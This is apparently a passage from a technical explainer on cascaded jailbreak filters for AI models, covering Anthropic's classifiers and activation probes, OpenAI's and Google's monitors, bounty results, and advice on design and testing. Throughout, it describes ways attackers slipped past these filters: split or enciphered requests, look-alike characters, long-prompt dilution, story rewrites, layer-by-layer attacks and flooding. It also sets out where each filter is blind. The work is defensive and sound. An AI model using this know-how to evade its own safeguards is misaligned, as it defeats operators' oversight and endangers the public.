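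The first was an any-block pipeline. An input filter, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, checked each request, and an output filter, fine-tuned from a smaller model, checked the answer as Claude wrote it. Both were trained on synthetic conversations that language models generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with, such as college chemistry homework. According to Anthropic, the first generation of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

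The second system replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier, to stop the split requests and disguised answers that had got past them. It scores the request first, then rescores the conversation after each batch of tokens Claude writes. It keeps earlier computations in memory, so each rescoring only processes the new tokens. The researchers reused the existing input filter because it also worked well when it received the answers. Running a Haiku-sized model on the answers made the system about 50% more expensive than the first.

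In the third system, a smaller exchange classifier screened each exchange and escalated those it flagged to a newer exchange classifier. The fourth system replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How the probe scores a conversation

For each token, the guarded model computes a set of activations at every layer. The probe joins them into one long list of numbers, *aₜ*, and turns the list into a score:

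*zₜ* = *w* · *aₜ* + *b*

*pₜ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and training sets both. The weighted sum *zₜ*, called a logit, can be any number, and the second line converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95.

One odd token can produce a very high logit in a harmless conversation, and a single flag can interrupt an answer. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits of the last 16 tokens:

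*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16

If one token has a logit of 9 and the other 15 have −3, the average is −2.25 and the score is about 0.10. If all 16 have a logit of 3, the score is 0.95. Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

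Training the probe posed another problem, because each conversation had a single label but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later becomes harmful. An ordinary training loss (a penalty for wrong scores) pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's penalty by how harmful the probe already considered that token:

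weight of token *t* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / sum of exp(*z̄*/τ) over all tokens

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits, and the researchers used τ = 1. If three tokens have smoothed logits of −4, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty in training for scoring a harmless opening low, even if the conversation turns harmful later. In a harmless conversation, the highest score receives nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

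The researchers tested this design on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers, using a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They set each filter's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as few as the larger. Probes that used fewer of the model's layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is less of a problem when a first stage escalates flagged requests than when it blocks them.

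Because the probe keeps running while the model answers, it can still flag a disguised request that the model decodes only as it writes. But the stored exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about very long conversations.

### Why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

The researchers compared how each pair of filters ranked exchanges from the stored attacks, from least to most harmful. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the larger classifier's. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier also let through fewer attacks than either alone, while averaging those of the two classifiers helped only modestly.

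The likely reason is that they work from different evidence. Both classifiers are language models that learn their own way of representing the conversation's text, while the probe uses the representation computed by the guarded model. This difference remained even though the probe trained on much the same conversations, with labels from another text classifier.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from using activations, because the probe also relied on a larger model than the classifiers did. A text classifier of that size might disagree with the smaller ones too. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used to measure it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

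It is also unclear whether probes are harder to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's answer much more easily than its internal representations. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), warned that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. The study's test attacks came from people who had been targeting other filters.

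That study also found that a two-stage cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than its strongest filter alone, because the first stage removed more of that filter's false positives than of its correct detections. The researchers doubted that this advantage would hold against an attacker who could reliably keep the first stage from flagging anything. They suggested improving the cascade by using the first stage's score in the final decision or by escalating only when that score is uncertain. Anthropic's production system does the first.

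### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates a conversation, the system computes a final logit from both stages:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Here the first stage's score still counts after escalation, with 55% of the weight in the final score, whereas an ordinary escalate-on-flag cascade ignores it once an input has been escalated. Suppose the probe escalates any logit above −3 and the system blocks any final logit above 0 (Anthropic hasn't published its thresholds). If a conversation barely crosses the first threshold, the probe contributes about 0.55 × −3 = −1.65 to the final logit. The classifier's logit must then be above 3.67, or about 97.5% confidence, for the system to block the conversation. If the probe's logit is 2 instead, a classifier score of just over 8% is enough.

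An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore lets more requests exit before the classifier runs and raises the confidence the classifier needs to block the rest. On the stored attacks, a cascade that combined both scores still let through fewer attacks than the larger classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. But nobody had designed those attacks to lower the probe's score.

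### How testers attacked the four systems

Anthropic also paid people to attack each system. It gave them access to a guarded model and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to many forbidden questions. Testers had eight target questions for each system. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and testers reported how long each attack took to develop.

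To grade an answer, language models first listed the key information that a model without safeguards would give. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as that model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The researchers counted attempts only from users with a refusal rate above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

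The last column in this table gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| System | Cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
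| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The probe cascade's refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original filters. In the direct comparison, though, the first system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the probe cascade refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

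### Whether the later systems were harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe cascade was the most robust of the four. It had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability.

The intervals in the table are based on the assumption that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events whose count follows a Poisson distribution. Each interval covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count, and all four overlap. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none about 48% of the time. The data therefore can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

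The evidence that exchange classifiers helped is somewhat better. The three systems that use them had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate filters. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifiers would occur about 4.5% of the time.

Even these calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the discoveries aren't independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a tester who finds one weakness may quickly find others like it.

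The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading lists, for practice. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but testers may have reported fewer partial attacks once those paid less. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the change of model matters little for the first comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

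Discovery times don't settle the question either. The one vulnerability in the probe cascade took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system, according to the paper. But a system with 13 discoveries is more likely to have a quick one than a system with only one. The average discovery time for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than for the probe cascade.

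Full universal jailbreaks, which get the model to answer all eight questions, were rarer. Testers found four against the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade.

The probe cascade's compute savings are far more certain than any gain in robustness. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and testers didn't find it noticeably easier to break.

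### Successful attacks outside the bounty programme

Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote is more informative for a defender than the main result, because it shows that the paid testers missed attacks that existed. It also makes the absence of universal jailbreaks against the probe cascade less reassuring, since that result comes from the same kind of programme.

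In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, doesn't specify which version of Anthropic's system the institute attacked, but describes one that had seen a single fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of human testing. This fits the first generation better than the probe cascade, whose record is 1,736 hours with no universal jailbreak, since Anthropic says its bounty programme for the first-generation filters produced one. The institute therefore probably tested an earlier version, and its success isn't direct evidence about the probe cascade.

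During development and testing, Anthropic found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers could also work as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, describes the cascade mentioned earlier. The first tier is a topic filter for biology. The second, according to OpenAI, is a reasoning model that decides which listed category of biological threat the text falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. In each turn, both tiers run on the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

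OpenAI also uses smaller classifiers to select what its internal safety reasoner assesses, according to its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the reasoner finds unsafe content.

The GPT-5 card gives results for each tier.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
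| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall rates, which gives about 80%, doesn't yield the cascade's recall because the rates were measured on different kinds of requests. The monitor was tested on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an older version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests should be higher. The topic classifier's 96.0% is its recall on biology questions in general, nearly all of which are harmless, so its recall on dangerous requests may differ. If it missed 4% of those too, a single check could catch at most 96% of them, however good the monitor was, but the cascade checks at several points in a turn and so has more than one chance to catch a request.

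OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the design to cybersecurity and reports recall for the whole cascade, again on difficult examples. The last column shows the calculated share that two independent checks would catch together.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall | Expected overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
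| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" counts conversations caught by either check, as seems likely, the two miss many of the same cybersecurity conversations. Checking answers alone catches 79.8%, and adding the prompt check raises this by less than one percentage point. Both checks use the same topic filters, monitor and policy, which may explain the overlap. In biology, the second check adds about five points.

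For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This is an escalate-on-flag cascade that runs mid-answer, much like Anthropic's.

According to the GPT-5.6 card, outside testers at UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. UK AISI had much more information than an ordinary attacker, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

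OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. With the safeguards in place, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83% without the safeguards. After further changes to the safeguards, the model completed none. This last result is weak evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI already knew about the one it was blocking.

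Testing on biology had more favourable results. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan reported 277 successful jailbreaks of GPT-5 in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor on answers would have blocked 58, and that the other two were grading errors. The research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and found one possible way past every layer, but it substantially reduced the quality of the answers.

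OpenAI has since concentrated more on the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that Astra's safeguards build on those of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get stricter refusals, and the filters use more context when checking them. Better refusals give some protection when a topic filter misses a request, because the model can still decline it.

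### What a topic filter can miss

A dangerous request may not appear to be about a dangerous subject. If a user replaces chemical names with innocent words, a small topic classifier may not detect any chemistry in the message. Encoded text and split requests can exit at the first tier for the same reason, even if the reasoning monitor could have interpreted them correctly.

A jailbreak filter can flag a disguised message without identifying its subject, because the disguise itself is suspicious. For example, the rules behind Anthropic's training data classify teaching the model a new cipher as forbidden content, which helped Anthropic's filters detect split requests as the model reassembled them.

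But a topic filter has an advantage with plainly worded requests. A question about growing a pathogen is about biology whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or from someone pretending to be one. The topic filter escalates it in both cases and leaves the stronger model to judge intent. A harm filter at the first stage has to judge intent itself, and it may confidently allow a harmful request that sounds like professional work.

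The two kinds of first stage therefore tend to have opposite blind spots, and a service could escalate whenever either one flags a request. OpenAI already does something similar within its topic filters. On Sol and Terra, a message escalates if any topic classifier flags it, and some of those classifiers use activations. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reveal the subject even when the wording doesn't. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, lacks this protection because it has only an updated version of the older topic classifiers. OpenAI's published recall figures don't separate disguised requests from plain ones, so the size of the difference is unknown from those figures.

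### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes screen prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that the length of a prompt alone could cause a blind spot. They trained their probes on short prompts because training on long ones raised the cost 22-fold. One standard design, which takes a weighted average over all tokens, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. A simpler design that gives every token equal weight missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts.

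As with gibberish in long prompts, the solution was to stop averaging over the whole text. The probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. This reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3%, while the probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But keeping the highest score can easily cause false positives. A version that scored single tokens instead of windows missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

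The researchers compared the improved probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that can serve as its second stage.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plainly worded | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

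Neither filter is always better, which helps explain why the two together made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone. They did best when about 8% of the test prompts were sent to Flash. The weighting counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low weighted error doesn't necessarily mean that few attacks get through.

A confidence-band cascade is most at risk from rewritten attacks, shown in the last row of the table. Flash missed about half as many of these as the probe did, but in a cascade it would never receive the ones that the probe confidently scored as harmless. The published cascade results come from test data rather than from Google's deployed probes.

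### Whether a probe can work alone

If probes become accurate enough, a service could drop the second stage, which would remove the risk that an early exit keeps a request from reaching a better filter. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report progress towards this at Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it keeps a running memory of the conversation, updated at every token.

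The researchers also used a language model to divide each training conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations, and to label each piece as harmful or safe. The probe could therefore learn that a harmful request followed by a refusal contains one harmful piece and one safe one. In tests, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to check the text. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%.

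The probe may lead partly because the same process labelled both its training data and the test data. The researchers also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had developed against Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to Beam, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would withstand attacks aimed at it.

False positives are the other obstacle. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. The rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but without a second stage to clear false positives, each one would directly affect a user. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of all traffic only because the classifier behind it clears nearly all of those conversations.

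## How to design and test a cascade against blind spots

The defender of a cascade has to change its design to help keep harmful requests from exiting early, and use audits, monitoring and testing to help find out how many still do.

### Converting text to a standard form

Look-alike letters and invisible characters can make a filter and the guarded model interpret the same message differently. A converter that runs before the first filter can undo many of these alterations by restoring ordinary letters, deleting invisible characters and repairing odd spacing. This follows the rule in CWE-180 to canonicalize input before validating it, applied here to ordinary text.

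*Baszta* (2026) reports a test of a safety classifier for Polish that gives a separate verdict for each kind of harm. The developers disguised 520 prompts with six kinds of character changes, which altered 8.7% of the verdicts. Putting a converter in front of the classifier reduced this to 3.0%, and look-alike letters no longer had an effect. But the developers generated the disguises themselves and acknowledge that the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

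Conversion takes almost no computation, but developers shouldn't also apply it to their training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of machine-written text, found that doing so removed the disguised examples the detector needed to learn from. Converting text only when the detector was in use was an effective defence.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking text both before and after conversion, and logging what the converter removed, because conversion can remove the signs of a disguise. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that compares each of its 93 patterns with four versions of every input, although each extra version adds another chance of a false positive.

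The operator must also choose whether the model receives the original text or the converted text. If the filter clears the converted text but the model gets the original, the model may still interpret the request differently from the filter. Sending the model the converted text prevents this mismatch but can damage text where unusual characters matter, such as Russian names or mathematics. Either way, a converter can't decode a cipher that nobody anticipated, and it leaves a plainly worded request unchanged.

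### Escalating unfamiliar text by default

GuardChain's middle stage gave low scores to prompts full of unknown words because it had no way to indicate a lack of evidence. An operator can add a second score for how much an input differs from the filter's training data, and escalate any input that scores high on it, whatever its harm score. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses such a score to flag unfamiliar jailbreaks, which the developers then use for further training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested the idea on seven kinds of failure that were absent from the training data, including extreme flattery and deception about tool use. Adding a detector of unfamiliar input to a guard model could improve detection of these failures.

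The same default suits unreadable text, provided the next stage can read it. *ClawGuard* (2026) protects AI agents from hostile instructions hidden in the material they process, and it holds disguised commands until the user approves them. This makes sense when the user is the likely victim, but when the user may be the attacker, the decision has to go to a stronger filter or a human reviewer.

The extra load depends on how much ordinary traffic is unfamiliar. If a first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic and the new rule adds another 3%, the second stage runs about 55% more often. People who write in less common languages or about specialised subjects would wait longer, though a good second stage would still clear their messages. The rule does not help against attacks written in ordinary professional language, because they look familiar.

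### Setting thresholds for the whole chain

Developers often choose a first-stage threshold by testing that stage alone. For example, the fast stage of *SafeLens* (2026), a two-stage video filter, decides 67.4% of inputs at a confidence threshold of 0.9 and is right about 94.9% of those. It therefore gets about 3.4% of all inputs wrong, but these figures don't show how many of these errors were misses or how many the slow stage would have corrected.

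A cascade can also miss too many harmful requests even when each stage meets its own target. Suppose an operator wants an escalate-on-flag cascade to miss at most 10% of harmful requests. If each of two independent stages misses 10%, the cascade misses 19%. To reach 10%, the operator could let stage one miss 2% and stage two about 8%, which means escalating more traffic, or let stage one miss 8% and stage two about 2%, which probably means refusing more harmless requests. The operator can't tell which option is better by testing one stage alone.

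*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) chooses both thresholds together. It searches large document collections using a small model on short extracts, then the same model on full documents, then a large model. It compares pairs of thresholds on a random sample, rules out those it can't show to be accurate enough, and picks the remaining pair that needs the least computation. If no pair passes, the large model processes everything. Changing the first threshold also changes which documents reach the later stages, so the later threshold may no longer suit them. For the same reason, *CalexNet* (2025) calibrates each later stage only on inputs that get past the earlier ones. Including easy inputs that exit earlier would make a later stage's precision look too high.

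*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar statistics to a safety cascade. A probe scores every conversation, and a second small probe predicts how much a large language model would improve on that score. If the predicted improvement is high enough, the cascade escalates the conversation to the large model. This can catch the first probe's confident errors. In one example, the first probe gave a low score to a conversation about damaging someone's car, and a rule based on uncertainty would not have escalated it. The second probe did, and the large model corrected the error.

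The researchers wanted a threshold that would keep the whole cascade at least 80% accurate, with at most a 10% chance of falling short. They compared two ways of choosing it in 500 random splits of their data. When they accepted any threshold that looked accurate enough on the sample, the cascade fell short of the target on new data 43.6% of the time. Requiring a statistical test first reduced this to 5.6%. However, the cascades that passed the test escalated 45.2% of conversations on average, compared with 20.8% without the test, and in 34% of the splits no threshold passed.

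Both guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the sample, but an attacker can send inputs that don't. He and colleagues require fresh calibration for each new collection, and their guarantee covers only agreement with the last stage, which can be wrong. The threshold in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) detects 97.4% of damaged crops in Kenyan validation data, but it may detect a very different share elsewhere. A safety operator should also set the target for harmful requests alone.

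### Judging the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question, to catch answers that look harmless on their own. In Anthropic's tests, replacing separate filters with an exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities and used about 50% more compute, though the counts were small (2 with the exchange classifier, in fewer attempts, against 13 with separate filters).

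An exchange classifier is also exposed to text written by the attacker, who can try to include wording that misleads it, while an output filter receives only what the model wrote. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a service could run both, although they tested the exchange classifier alone for simplicity.

### Random audits

A random audit sends the last stage a small share of the requests that earlier stages allowed. It can run after the user has received an answer, so it adds no delay.

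Suppose the operator audits a share *s* of these requests and the second stage catches a share *r* of the harmful ones. If an attacker repeats an attack *n* times, and the results are independent, then

P(caught at least once) = 1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)ⁿ

With *s* = 1%, *r* = 90% and *n* = 500, this is 1 − 0.991⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The chance of catching an attack is only 0.9% if it is used once and 60% if it is used 100 times. On average, about 110 attempts get through before the first detection. Audits therefore limit how long an attack keeps working, but they do little against someone who needs only one answer.

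Assuming independence is again optimistic, because 500 copies of one attack use the same disguise. Suppose the second stage always catches 90% of disguises and never catches the other 10%. The chance of catching the attack is then 0.90 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), or about 89%, and more repetitions can't raise it above 90%.

#### Estimating the miss rate

The same audits can estimate how much the first stage misses. Let *k* be the number of harmful requests that the audit finds, and *D* the number that the second stage catches among requests escalated in the usual way. Each audited request stands for 1/*s* requests, so

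estimated miss rate = (*k*/*s*) / (*k*/*s* + *D*)

The second stage's misses cancel out if it catches the same share of both groups. But hard requests tend to be hard for both stages, so the second stage probably catches a smaller share of the requests that got past the first, which would make the estimate too low.

In the earlier example, the cascade receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The first stage misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. It allows about 949,000 requests, including 100 harmful ones, and escalates about 51,000. The second stage catches 90% of the 900 harmful requests that escalate, so *D* is 810. Auditing 1% of the allowed requests adds about 9,500 second-stage runs a day, an increase of 19%. On average, the audit includes one missed harmful request a day, which the second stage has a 90% chance of catching.

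| Missed requests found in one day | Estimated miss rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 41% |
| 1 | 11% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 27% or more | 6% |

The true rate is 10%, but on two days in five the audit finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. To reduce the typical error to about a fifth of the estimate, the operator needs around 25 finds, which takes four weeks and about 264,000 extra runs. If the second stage also flags 1% of harmless requests, reviewers have to separate those 25 finds from about 2,600 false alarms.

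Sampling some traffic more heavily reduces the number of runs needed to find missed requests. Suppose half of the missed requests are among the 5% of early-allowed traffic that looks most unfamiliar. Auditing 10% of that group and 0.5% of the rest takes slightly fewer runs than the uniform 1% audit but includes about five times as many missed requests. The operator then estimates the total by counting each missed request found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 200. Some audits must still cover ordinary-looking traffic, because an unsuspected blind spot will probably be there.

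### What a service's responses reveal

The wording of a refusal can show an attacker whether a filter or the model refused, and its timing can show how far the request got through the cascade. If a cascade answers plain questions quickly but pauses on escalated ones, the delay reveals which requests the first stage flagged.

In *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI and others, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) beat a layered pipeline by attacking each layer separately. They recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the guarded model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. To keep response times from revealing which stage blocked a request, they suggest running every stage even after one has flagged it. They also advise companies to restrict access to their filters and to any close relatives of those filters offered as open models or moderation services. Filters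 should differ from models that an attacker could practise on, and a company can make them differ by using private training data or a private base model.

Running every stage on blocked requests alone adds little computation, because those requests are rare. But an escalate-on-flag cascade would have to run its last stage on all traffic to hide an early allow this way, which would remove the computational savings. Holding every answer for a fixed minimum time uses no extra computation, but it slows the service for everyone. With uniform refusals, honest users can't tell what to change in their requests.

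These measures slow an attacker's search but don't stop it. The automated method that UK AISI used against Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters needed only to know whether each input was blocked.

### Monitoring across requests, sessions and accounts

That method does produce many flagged queries, which an operator can notice. UK AISI needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and 800,000 against OpenAI's, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It says that repeated flags on ordinary accounts would probably have led to a ban. Spread over 1,000 accounts, 660,000 queries would still be 660 per account, many of them flagged. The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each interaction alone. A cascade can do this with little extra work, because its first stage already scores every request and the operator only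 has to keep the scores.

Monitoring can also catch harmful tasks whose parts look harmless on their own. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who opens many accounts and gives each one a harmless-looking piece of a hacking task. The monitor has to combine evidence from different accounts to recognise the task.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks three signals within a session: how far the topic has moved from where it started, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the model is refusing less often. Adding the signals together ranked a harmful session above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network trained on artificial conversations scored 92% on conversations that included attacks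 written by people. The open guard model Qwen3Guard scored 99.7% on the same conversations when it received the full transcript, so a service that can run a good guard on whole conversations may not need a special session monitor.

Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in a public collection of such conversations. Every harmful session had three user messages and every harmless session had one, so counting messages would give a perfect score. In their own tests, they matched the lengths of harmful and harmless sessions.

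Monitoring requires a service to store and link people's conversations, which many users won't want. Shared networks and popular templates can also make unrelated people look coordinated, so a match across accounts is better grounds for review than for an automatic ban.

### When the second stage is overloaded

Escalations can exceed the second stage's capacity even without an attack. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides only when it is confident and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. A version without the paper's calibration training, using a threshold chosen to defer at most 20% of development examples, deferred 58% to 66% of examples from three unfamiliar benchmarks. A service that had planned for 20% would need about three times its planned second-stage capacity.

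Suppose the service in the audit example can check 100,000 escalated requests a day, and a surge of unfamiliar but harmless text raises escalations to 300,000. The 900 harmful requests that stage one flags are spread evenly among those 300,000. The operator has to decide what happens to the 200,000 requests that stage two can't check.

| What happens to the excess | Harmful requests allowed, of 1,000 | Harmless requests refused because of the overload |
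|---|---|---|
| No overload | 190 | None |
| Allow | 730 | None |
| Block | 130 | 199,400 |

If the filter allows the excess requests, an attacker can weaken it by flooding it. If it blocks them, an attacker can use the same flood to shut out other users, and in this example the filter would refuse a fifth of all traffic. Raising the first stage's threshold until the load fits also allows the excess, but the requests that exit early are those with the lowest scores, including any disguised ones.

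A better arrangement limits how many escalations each account can cause, so a flood uses up the sender's own allowance first. Requests over the limit can wait in a queue. If the queue grows too long, the default for unchecked requests can depend on the possible harm. A service might refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, but answer those about minor rule-breaking and review them later. Operators should test these defaults under load before an attack occurs.

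### Measuring misses at each stage and for the whole chain

The most useful test runs every stage on every test input, even when the live system would have stopped early. The operator can then see which stages would have flagged each input. Here are invented results for 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Stage two flags | Stage two allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one flags | 760 | 60 |
| Stage one allows | 130 | 50 |

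Stage one misses 180 requests and stage two misses 110. An escalate-on-flag cascade misses 240, and an any-block pipeline with the same filters misses 50. The 130 requests that only stage two flags are the blind spot caused by tiering. A lower threshold at stage one might catch some of them. Catching the 50 that both stages allow requires a new filter or a decoder.

The operator should make a separate table for each type of attack, because an average can hide a type that always gets through. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built would have flagged most of the successful attacks in their records. But testers had produced 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours they tried for, and for 16 of those, the probe would have missed at least one successful attack.

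### Unseen attacks, harmless traffic and adaptive testers

A test set that resembles the training data is a poor measure of how well a filter catches new attacks. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for training, setting thresholds and final testing, and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. For example, they trained on harmless traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They never trained on the known jailbreaks or on the requests rewritten as stories. Designers can also separate the data by attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on stored attacks, they used only attacks from people whose work was not in the training data.

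Rewriting a harmful request can accidentally make it harmless, and a filter that then allows it hasn't missed anything. Kramár and colleagues therefore used a language model to check that the guarded model's response to each rewritten request was harmful.

Harmless test traffic should include ordinary requests and ones that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues used questions about famous security breaches and long conversations that seem to lead towards an attack but never reach one. The operator should fix the thresholds before testing on new traffic, so that any rise in false positives is visible. Alfano and colleagues did this with 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, and their probe flagged about 18. Finally, the operator can run the cascade on live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did for a month.

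These tests don't replace having people and programs try to beat the whole cascade. Testers should know about the defences and keep adjusting their attacks. It helps to run the test both with account bans, to see what an outsider could achieve, and without them, to see what protection remains if monitoring fails.

### How many refusals a filter causes

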